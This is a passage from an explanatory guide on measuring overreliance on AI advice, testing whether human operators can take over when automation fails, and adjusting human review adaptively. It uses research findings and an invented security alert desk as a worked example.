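Schemmer and colleagues have each person answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. They leave out every case in which the first answer already matches the advice, since the person might have kept that answer anyway. The remaining cases give two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
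- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Subtracting the first ratio from 1 gives the rate of underreliance, and subtracting the second from 1 gives the rate of overreliance.

Suppose the invented company tests an analyst by asking whether each of 200 recorded alerts is an intrusion, yes or no. All the results are invented.

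| First answers | Cases | After seeing the advice, the analyst | Right at the end | Agrees with the AI at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | Keeps the answer | 140 | 140 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps the answer | 0 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | Switches in 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the analyst right | 15 | Holds firm in 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | | 179 | 181 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 9/15, or 0.60. The analyst overrelied in 6 of the 15 cases where overreliance was possible. The advice raised the analyst's score from 155 to 179 out of 200 (89.5 per cent), but the AI alone scored 180.

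The agreement rate measures neither overreliance nor underreliance. The analyst agreed with the AI in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the AI was right in 90 per cent, which a manager could easily take for well-judged reliance. But anyone who accepts the AI's answer in 36 of the 55 disagreements has the same agreement rate, whether or not those answers are right. If the AI was right in all 36, the analyst finishes with 191 right answers and no overreliance. If it was right in only 21, the analyst has given up a right answer in all 15 possible cases and finishes with 161.

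Researchers also count overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an older definition, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The older definition includes the 5 cases where the analyst and the AI were both wrong from the start, so the same analyst overrelied in 11 of 20 cases, or 55 per cent instead of 40. A company comparing its figure with a published one has to check which definition the researchers used.

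It also needs both ratios, because a design can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only highlighted features of the case. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong than people who saw no explanation.

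Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from about 30 to 39 per cent, while relative self-reliance stayed near 70 per cent. The increase only just reached the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.05), and people who saw the highlighted words got only 56 per cent of the reviews right.

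A single analyst's ratios are even less certain. With 6 errors in 15 cases, the analyst's true rate of overreliance could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 64 per cent.

### Telling good advice from bad

An analyst can avoid wrong advice by recognizing it, or simply by rejecting most advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, gives separate measures of ability and tendency. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

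*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong has a *d′* of 0. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting advice.

In the 55 disagreements of the invented test, *H* is 0.75 and *F* is 0.40. The resulting *d′* of 0.93 means the analyst has some ability to tell good advice from bad, and the *c* of −0.21 means the analyst leans slightly towards accepting advice.

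When this analyst and the AI disagree, the AI is right 40 times out of 55. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the standard model holds, an analyst with the same *d′* would do best by accepting about 48 of the AI's 55 answers. The expected score would rise from 179 to about 182, slightly above the AI's, although the analyst would accept about 11 of the 15 wrong answers instead of 6. Training that only made the analyst more suspicious would reduce overreliance but also lower the number of right decisions.

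An overall score can hide a change of this kind, because people working with an AI that is usually right can score better just by accepting more of its advice. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 per cent of cases, and explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on it appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7 per cent) and without them (40.0 per cent). The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experimenters warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

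In a small test, the analyst may also accept none of the wrong advice, which makes *F* 0 and *d′* infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count of accepted answers and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can recognize AI teammates. With this correction, an analyst who accepts none of 5 wrong answers has an *F* of 0.083, while one who accepts none of 20 has an *F* of 0.024. If their hit rates are equal, their *d′* values differ by 0.6 although both rejected all the wrong advice. The company should therefore compare *d′* only between tests of the same size.

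### The cost of relying at the wrong rate

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the evidence, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to earn a good result. It calculates how much of the person's shortfall comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely, and how much from accepting it in the wrong cases.

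| Decision-maker in the invented test | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always uses the AI, which is better than always using the analyst | 180 |
| Ideal: chooses the right answer in every disagreement | 195 |
| Ideal, but has to accept the AI's answer in 36 disagreements, as the analyst did | 191 |
| The analyst | 179 |

The *reliance loss* is 195 − 191 = 4 cases. The *discrimination loss*, from accepting the wrong 36 answers, is 191 − 179 = 12 cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most cases that choosing between the two answers could add to the baseline. Here that is 15, so the results are 0.27 and 0.80. They add up to more than 1 because the analyst did worse than the baseline.

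Guo and colleagues also define overreliance differently, as accepting advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would. The ideal decision-maker accepts 40 of the 55 answers and the analyst only 36, so by this definition the analyst *under*relies, despite accepting wrong advice six times. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a distinction that explains the conflict. In outcome-graded reliance, each acceptance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. In strategy-graded reliance, it is judged by whether accepting the advice was sensible given what the person could know. For example, accepting an answer that has a 95 per cent chance of being right is reasonable even when the answer turns out to be wrong.

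It is hard to determine what the person could know. The figure of 195 assumes that the evidence always shows who is right, so Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker know only which group a case belongs to. Suppose the records show only whether the clerk might be travelling. The AI is right in 4 of the 15 disagreements where travel is possible and in 36 of the other 40. The best policy is to reject the AI's answer in the first group and accept it in the second, which gives a total of 187. The reliance loss becomes 3.2 cases and the discrimination loss 4.8. If nothing in the records separated the AI's errors from its right answers, the best policy would be to accept every AI answer.

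Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. People accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting answers in the wrong cases reduced it much more. If analysts at an alert desk showed the same pattern, telling them that the AI often mistakes travel for theft would be more useful than a general warning to be careful.

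This method can also give serious errors more weight. The two ratios count a wrongly blocked account and a wrongly isolated payroll server equally, but the company can replace the number of right answers with the hours each decision saves or wastes. It has to simplify the decision, however, because Guo and colleagues allow only two choices, the person's first answer or the AI's. Their calculation doesn't cover an analyst who rejects both "block" and "close" and calls the clerk instead.

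### When the analyst has no answer of their own

To measure overreliance, both Schemmer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues need to know what the person would have answered without the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments got this by having people answer before seeing the advice. That works when people can first judge the material themselves, such as by reading a whole hotel review. At the invented alert desk, the AI collects and interprets the records, so the analyst has no independent first judgment.

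Hiding the rating until the analyst answers only partly solves this, because the analyst still works from facts the AI selected. If the AI leaves out a crucial login, the analyst will probably give the same wrong answer as the AI. The ratios exclude cases where both were wrong, so they don't count this error even though the AI caused it.

Suppose that in 7 of the 15 cases where only the analyst was right, the analyst needed a record that the AI's summary leaves out. With only the summary, the analyst starts with the wrong answer in those 7 cases. If the analyst keeps the right answer in 6 of the other 8, relative self-reliance is 6/8, or 0.75, up from the earlier 0.60. But the original records would have supported right answers in all 15 cases, so the true figure is 6/15, or 0.40.

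The first judgment is even harder to isolate when the analyst can question the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that people using a language model go back and forth with it, adopt parts of its answers and let its wording shape their next question, so there may be no single moment when they accept or reject advice. The methods they propose include controlled tests with planted errors and records of whether people check what the model tells them.

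### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, the company replaces some of the AI's correct assessments with wrong ones and counts how many of the wrong ones the analyst accepts. The company knows the right answers, so it doesn't need the analyst's first judgment. It can also plant errors in the stages that the AI has taken over. For example, it might remove a login from the summary to test observation, or have the AI label an obvious theft as travel to test interpretation.

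The original records must contain something that would reveal the planted error, and the analyst must be able to open them. Otherwise the analyst could catch the error only by chance. The test software also has to intercept any resulting action, so that the error doesn't block a real account or leave a real intruder alone. Simulated alerts and copies of resolved ones are safer than live alerts.

The hardest choice is how many AI errors to include. Real errors may be too rare to study, so experimenters tend to include far more. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose test reviews on which it was right only half the time so that they had enough wrong advice to measure both ratios. However, their participants may have kept their own answers partly because so much of the advice looked doubtful.

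Suppose 2 per cent of the invented AI's assessments are wrong, or 4 in a shift of 200 alerts. Planting 20 more errors per shift would raise the error rate to 12 per cent, so the analyst would be working with a noticeably worse AI. Planting 2 per shift would raise it to only 3 per cent, but the company would then need 25 shifts to collect 50 planted errors. If the analyst accepted 20 of those, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 28 to 54 per cent.

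Analysts also learn during the test. An analyst who discovers a planted error will probably check more carefully for a while, so the company will underestimate overreliance at other times. If the company explains each error afterwards, the analyst gets better at catching that kind but perhaps no better at catching others. An analyst who isn't told may still hold the false belief when handling the next alerts. In a simulation, the company can leave the belief uncorrected to measure its effect on later decisions, but on a live desk it should correct the belief quickly.

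Published experiments don't help much to predict how fast this learning happens. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments measured reliance in one-off interactions, and that researchers have rarely studied how it changes as people gain experience with a system. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The best compromise seems to be to keep planting errors indefinitely, at a low rate, of several kinds and at unpredictable times. Analysts should know that the company does this, even if they don't know when, so that their extra caution becomes part of normal work and doesn't disappear when a test ends.

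The company can learn more from each planted error by logging whether the analyst opened the original records before deciding. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may indicate overreliance even when the usual measures look good. Opening a record doesn't prove that the analyst read it, but an analyst who opens records equally often for right and wrong assessments probably isn't noticing which assessments are suspicious.

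Ibrahim and colleagues also propose a calibration curve, which plots how often people accept the AI's output against how often it is right. Suppose the AI is right about 95 per cent of the alerts it rates with high confidence and 60 per cent of those it rates with low confidence, and the analyst accepts 93 per cent of the first group and 91 per cent of the second. The curve is nearly flat, which shows that the analyst makes little use of the difference in accuracy. This comparison doesn't need a first judgment either, but somebody has to establish later whether the AI was right about the alerts.

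### Control groups and split cases

To find out whether the analyst would have been right without the AI, the company can give the same recorded cases to a control group that works from the original records with no AI. Planted errors can't show this. *Beyond AI advice* uses this comparison for data that has no record of a first answer. For each case, the method divides the change the advice produced by the largest change it could have produced.

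Suppose 80 per cent of a control group correctly recognizes an alert as theft. The AI rates it as travel, and only 48 per cent of the analysts who see that rating get it right. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points out of a possible 80, so analysts accepted it at an estimated rate of 0.40. If only 5 per cent of the control group had recognized the theft, the advice could have lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and one or two analysts could change the estimate a lot.

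This method captures the harm from a misleading summary, because the control group never sees the summary. But it estimates how a group behaves, so it can't identify which analysts need training. It also needs more analysts than a small desk employs. The two groups must be equally skilled. The control group must also have enough time to collect the records itself, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of rushing.

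A control group can also show whether the AI has changed how readily analysts call an alert an intrusion. To check this, the company recalculates *d′* and *c*, counting a recognized intrusion as a hit and a harmless alert called an intrusion as a false alarm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the measures this way to compare 290 people in five groups, one without AI, as they judged whether a theme was present. On the alert desk, a higher *c* among analysts with the AI would mean they had become more inclined to call alerts harmless.

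A smaller company can split the cases instead of the staff. The software randomly selects some incidents, and the analyst investigates all the alerts in those incidents from the original records, without the AI. If the software selected individual alerts instead, the analyst might read the AI's explanation of one alert before investigating another from the same intruder unaided.

Split cases use real work and a realistic error rate, but they take time. In the invented first design, the analyst has 16 minutes to spare in each shift. An alert takes 4 minutes unaided and 2 minutes 12 seconds with the AI's facts and evidence, so doing 8 alerts unaided would use about 14 of the spare minutes. If the AI runs in the background and is wrong on 2 per cent of alerts, those 8 will include one of its errors about every six shifts. Collecting 20 errors, as many as in the 200-case test, would take about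 125 shifts. By then, both the AI and the analyst may have changed. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" tests to track whether people's unaided performance declines, though they have tried the idea only in a computer simulation. Without such tests, a company could compare its analysts' aided decisions with an unaided standard they can no longer meet.

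For the invented company, the practical plan is to plant about two errors per shift and use the unaided alerts mainly to keep that standard up to date. It can use the control group only for major changes to the AI, and borrow analysts from another team if its own desk has too few.

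## Test whether the operator can take over when the AI fails

An analyst who works some alerts without the AI shows that they can still do the job from a fresh start. In a *takeover*, which researchers call "return to manual", the operator goes back to doing a step by hand after the automation fails. This is harder because the analyst has to continue, mid-shift, from a situation that the AI has been handling.

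### The out-of-the-loop problem

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, explains why takeovers go badly. Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but when they don't know how to automate a task, they leave it to people. One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

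An operator who takes over also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over doesn't have that time and can act only on minimal information.

Watching the automation isn't enough to keep an operator's understanding of the system up to date. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley,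 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it just above the Pacific.

Kaber and Endsley call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. They say operators who no longer directly control a process miss changes in it, trust the automation too much, and lose situation awareness and manual skill.

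In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then the system failed. People with higher levels of automation had lower situation awareness and made slower decisions after the failure, though intermediate levels preserved more awareness than full automation did. Reported workload didn't change measurably, so tiredness or overload probably doesn't explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people went from working out answers to passively receiving them. If they are right, analysts won't preserve their situation awareness by spending spare time reading the AI's conclusions.

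### Whether a higher degree of automation makes takeover worse

Researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it after a failure. They call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize the main evidence, their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

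Within each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau (τ). Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they have no overall relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
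| Performance after a takeover | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit during normal work is much better established than the harm after a failure. Five of the nine takeover experiments found worse performance at higher degrees of automation. The other four found little or no relation, or a weak one in the opposite direction. The *p* value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test for harm, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The method also counted every non-significant difference as a tie, so it could have missed real effects in small experiments.

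Individual experiments can also contradict the general pattern. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, and divided the work between student and computer in ten ways. In some of the 10-minute runs, the students had to work by hand for one minute at three random moments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also covers this experiment. The τ for takeover was only 0.03, and awareness tended to rise with the level of automation.

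The meta-analysis also makes a more specific claim, which matters for the invented alert desk, that the sharpest loss occurs when automation goes from supporting analysis to selecting actions. The suggested reason is that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose an action themselves. Six experiments compared automation on either side of this boundary, but only two measured takeover, and members of the meta-analysis team had carried out both. The average τ for takeover in those two was −0.90. The claim is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but two experiments are too few to establish the boundary.

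The AI collects and assesses the records in both of the company's designs, but in the second it also closes 150 alerts. If the boundary is real, the first design should harm the operator's ability to take over much less than the second.

### The dispute over expert operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that any of this applies to trained professionals in complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured takeover, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

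*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation from a computerized procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Workload and the handling of failures did not change measurably.

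Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system helping the crew kept working. A more capable assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the assistant itself to stop working or recommend wrong steps.

They also object to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties did fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had marked those ratings as support for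 it in their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, but they gave more weight to the performance measures.

The objection about the valve seems decisive on the question of takeover. The experiment is evidence that a working procedure system doesn't stop experts from handling a plant fault. Designers of such systems can use that result, but it can't establish that experts cope when the system itself fails.

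Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe other studies that also found no trade-off. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting failure performance, awareness or workload, but most participants were engineers working alone, and they could ignore the procedure system. In another, an automatic agent started up a whole plant, and operators had to help when it ran into failures. Process experts identified 17 probable cases in which operators were out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded after closer analysis that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. That study was exploratory and also varied staffing and displays, so it is weak evidence of no effect.

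In at least one experiment, experienced people had trouble when an aid failed for the first time. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens describes a simulation with 48 participants who had prior air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart and was right for several blocks of trials, then sent one aircraft into the path of another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was right, but the drop was much smaller for the half who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes. The experiment didn't include a failure of a simpler aid, so it doesn't show whether the drop grows with the degree of automation.

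Neither side has tested how experts handle the same kind of failure at several degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues say that how far the effect applies to complex work is still an open question. The meta-analysis is a reason to suspect the second design for the alert desk, but the company can't use it to predict how long its own analysts will take.

### Two aids in simulated air traffic control

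*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two aids that failed on the same cases. The study randomly assigned 204 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia to the aids, 102 to each. All the students first learned to find and resolve aircraft conflicts by hand, with half an hour of practice, and then worked through three half-hour scenarios.

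Two aircraft were in conflict if they would pass within 5 nautical miles of each other and less than 1,000 feet apart in height. The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths. Some of these would pass safely, so the student still had to judge each pair and intervene if necessary. The higher-degree aid found the conflicts and resolved them by telling one aircraft to climb. There were 30 conflicts and 18 near misses. Both aids missed the same 6 conflicts, two in each scenario, and gave no sign that they had failed.

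Students whose aid normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed (*p* < 0.01), a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. An aircraft flying at 510 knots, one of the speeds in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required separation. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of the aid's missed conflicts that they caught (*p* = 0.14).

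The highlighting aid also had a drawback, because its users intervened more often when two aircraft would have passed safely. They tended to report a higher workload too, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.08).

This is reasonable evidence that novices react more slowly when an aid has been acting for them. It doesn't show whether either group did worse than people with no aid, since nobody worked without one in the main scenarios. The times leave out the worst cases, which are the conflicts that students didn't resolve. The aids also failed on one conflict in five, so students who noticed the early failures had reason to expect more. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every 3 minutes for questions but left the aircraft on the screen, so students may have used the pauses to look for conflicts.

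In those pauses, the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the aid from 1 to 10. In the team's 2022 study, which used only the resolving aid, students whose trust rose above their own average were then slower to deal with a missed conflict, especially if they were trusting people to begin with. But in the 2025 study, each extra point of trust unexpectedly multiplied the odds of catching a missed conflict by 1.36.

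The two findings don't quite contradict each other, since one concerns speed and the other accuracy. Also, when Griffiths and colleagues analysed the aids separately, trust helped only users of the highlighting aid. With the resolving aid, trust had no significant effect on speed or accuracy, so the 2022 result did not replicate. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may have reflected students learning to predict what the highlighting aid would do. A manager could therefore be wrong to read a high trust score as a sign that an operator will take over badly.

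Students missed more conflicts when their workload or fatigue ratings were above their own average. A system could in principle use these ratings to reassign work, but they are no substitute for measuring a takeover.

### Loss of skill over months

A single session can't show what happens to analysts after half a year of rarely doing the work by hand. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who only monitors may become an inexperienced one. When such an operator takes over, they may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own actions. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

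Early tests of a new system can be too optimistic because the operators still have skills from doing the job manually. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) likewise says that unskilled people monitoring a system wouldn't know what they were looking at or looking for. The company should therefore report results separately for analysts who learned the job before the AI arrived and for newer analysts.

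In the invented shift, the unaided analyst investigated 120 alerts from the original records. The first design sets aside 8 alerts for unaided work, which cuts practice by 93 per cent. These numbers alone don't measure how much skill the analyst loses, because some skills need far less practice than others.

The "AI-off" tests that Di Santi and Florida propose would measure the loss directly. The company should give each analyst comparable sets of recorded alerts before it introduces the AI, and again three and six months afterward.

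The test also needs to separate lost skill from lost awareness, since both slow a takeover. In one simulated session, an analyst can study the network for 20 minutes, like Bainbridge's plant operators, and then work without the AI. In another, the AI can fail halfway through. If the analyst works as well as before in the first session but does badly in the second, lost awareness is the likelier problem. If they do badly in both, they have probably lost skill.

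Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. She mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, she recommended teaching operators general strategies for solving problems rather than fixed responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in normal work.

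### A takeover test for the alert desk

The numbers in this test are invented, and the company would run it on a simulated network. It needs at least three kinds of failure, because each demands something different from the analyst:

- The AI stops completely and the screen says so. The analyst has to cope with the whole queue.
- The AI stops receiving the backup server's logs but continues to rate alerts and close them. The analyst has to notice.
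- The AI misreads a salary transfer as theft and starts to isolate the payroll server. The analyst has to stop or reverse it.

The AI itself must fail in every case. An intrusion that the AI handles correctly is useful as a comparison, but using only that would repeat the problem with the nuclear experiment. The analyst must also discover the silent failures without help. Kaber and Endsley's students didn't have to notice a failure, because the computer handed them control. In another experiment that Wickens describes, people guided a robot arm, and the warning that the arm was near an obstacle failed along with the automation. The company should include a case like this, because a warning that depends on the AI may stop when the AI does.

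#### How rare and how late

Wickens stresses that people respond worst to the first failure, because they don't expect it. In the robot-arm experiment, participants practised for several hours with perfect automation, which then worked correctly for six trials and failed on the seventh. A test with a failure every few minutes would measure how people work with an AI they already distrust.

The company could wait until analysts have used the AI for several weeks, then give each of them a four-hour simulated session with one major failure at an unpredictable time in the second half. The AI's ordinary errors, about 2 in 100 alerts, should continue throughout. Some sessions should contain no major failure, or analysts will learn to expect one in every simulation. Each analyst can experience a first major failure only once, so the company should divide the three kinds of failure among its analysts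 and report repeat sessions separately. It can still use the repeat sessions to see whether analysts improve with practice.

#### What to time

The clock starts when the AI fails, even if the analyst notices much later. The observers record when the analyst notices, when they can explain what the AI missed or did wrong, and when they take the first correct action. The margin is then:

margin = time until harm − time to notice − time to understand − time to act and for the action to take effect

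Suppose an intruder will reach the backup server 30 minutes after the AI wrongly closes an alert. An analyst who needs 12 minutes to notice the failure, 9 to understand it and 2 to isolate the machine has 7 minutes to spare. The company should report how many analysts finish in time as well as how long they take. If 8 of 12 analysts isolate the machine in an average of 20 minutes and the other 4 never notice the failure, the average is within the 30-minute limit even though a third of the takeovers failed.

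A complete outage needs a different target, because even a perfect analyst can't keep up without the AI. During a one-hour outage, 25 alerts arrive. At 4 minutes each, the analyst can investigate only 15, which leaves 10 waiting. A sensible test is whether the analyst starts with the payroll and backup servers and calls for help early.

A silent failure creates more work than an obvious one. In the second design, the AI closes about 19 alerts an hour, so each hour before the analyst notices the failure adds about 75 minutes of work to reopen and reread them. The test should measure recovery time until someone has dealt with all of these alerts.

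#### How many operators

The company would need about 75 analysts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in speed between two designs as large as the one Griffiths and colleagues found. Few alert desks have that many people. A smaller desk should instead compare each analyst's time with the time limit.

A small test can expose a bad design but can't prove that a design is safe. If all 12 analysts take over in time, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 22 per cent. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, 59 analysts would all have to succeed. If 4 of 12 fail, the true rate is plausibly at least 10 per cent, which is already too high for an intrusion that could reach the salary data. These figures apply to one kind of failure, so the company would learn much less about each kind if it divided 12 analysts among three.

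#### When to change the allocation

A failed takeover doesn't always mean that the AI has too much of the work. The recorded times indicate what to change first.

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Analysts notice late or never | Add an alarm that doesn't depend on the AI |
| Analysts notice but can't work out what the AI missed | Show the records behind its assessments and closures |
| Analysts understand but respond badly, and also do badly in unaided sessions | Give them more practice by hand |
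| Analysts do each step well but still run out of time | Change the allocation |
| Analysts still fail after better displays and practice | Change the allocation |

The height display in Wickens's air traffic experiment is a reason to try the second remedy before giving up the benefits of automation. But no display helps if a failure does its damage before a person can respond. Bainbridge's rule was that people can take over if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure does harm within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

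The company should set its limit before the test. Suppose it allows at most one late takeover among 12 analysts, and 4 of them miss the silent failure in the second design even after the company adds an alarm and more practice. The company could have analysts decide all 30 alerts that involve the payroll server and let the AI go on closing the other low-risk alerts. Even if the AI had been closing all 30, this would add at most 120 minutes of work, for a total of at most 380 minutes in the 480-minute shift. The company would then have to repeat the test with analysts who haven't yet seen that failure.

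## Adjust human review while the system is running

*Adaptive allocation*, which most researchers call adaptive automation, changes the division of work while the system is running and can change it back an hour later. Giving the 30 payroll-server alerts back to analysts after a failed takeover test, by contrast, is a lasting change. With adaptive allocation, the AI on the invented alert desk could leave every decision to the analyst in quiet periods, as in the first design, and close low-risk alerts itself during a burst, as in the second. This would keep the second design's faster recovery without leaving 135 alerts unreviewed in every shift.

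### What triggers a change and who orders it

The table adapts the kinds of trigger described in *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The examples are invented.

| Trigger | Example on the alert desk | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Salaries go out within the hour | Covers only events that somebody foresaw |
| Workload | Ten alerts are waiting | An intruder can flood the queue |
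| Operator performance | The analyst misses planted errors | Reacts after performance has dropped |
| Physiology | Eye or heart measurements suggest overload | Readings change fast and also respond to emotion and speech |
| Operator's command | The analyst asks the AI to take over more | Adds a task when the analyst is busiest |

A system can combine triggers so that one makes up for another's weakness. Many experiments compared adaptive help with no help, which makes it hard to tell whether good timing helps at all. One experiment in the review avoided this problem by giving three groups automated help with a tracking task at different times. The first group got help when recordings of their brain activity indicated a high workload. The second got it on the first group's schedule, whatever their own workload, and the third got it at random times. The first group tracked better and reported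 less workload than the others.

Researchers sometimes call a system *adaptive* if it orders the change itself and *adaptable* if the operator does. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, prefer adaptive systems for tired operators, who may misjudge their own mental state. But in one experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, people supervising several vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they ordered the changes themselves, although their workload rose. In another, with a robot arm, a system that allowed both did best. Participants preferred to order changes themselves, partly because unexpected changes sometimes confused them.

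The invented company could let either the analyst or the software start a change in human review, and let the analyst cancel it. The security manager is responsible for the alerts the AI closes, so the manager should decide in advance when the AI may start closing them.

### The cost of switching

Every switch changes what the operator has to know and do. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators often don't notice when automation has changed mode. An analyst won't look for wrong closures if they don't notice that the AI has started closing alerts, and may leave alerts waiting if they don't notice that it has stopped.

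Switching can also disrupt the work. In one experiment in the review, it harmed performance when people were already busy, which is when an adaptive system is most likely to switch. In another, people played Tetris with intermittent help, and their play was disrupted both when the help started and when it stopped. The help followed a fixed schedule, so some of the disruption may have come from bad timing. Hinss and colleagues report several studies in which switching between tasks became more disruptive over one to three hours of work. They also describe a study in which adaptation improved performance but lowered situation awareness, so a company that measures only speed and accuracy could miss the harm.

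A single threshold makes frequent switching likely. If the AI starts closing alerts when ten are waiting and stops when there are nine, the allocation will change every few minutes while the queue hovers around ten. The company could instead have the AI start at ten and stop at three, and keep each arrangement for at least 20 minutes (all invented figures). A short delay before switching would help prevent brief peaks from triggering a change, and a warning would give the analyst time to prepare. In one study that Hinss and colleagues describe, people made almost 30 per cent fewer errors when a cue announced the switch, but the study reported no significance test.

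### Kaber and Endsley's experiment

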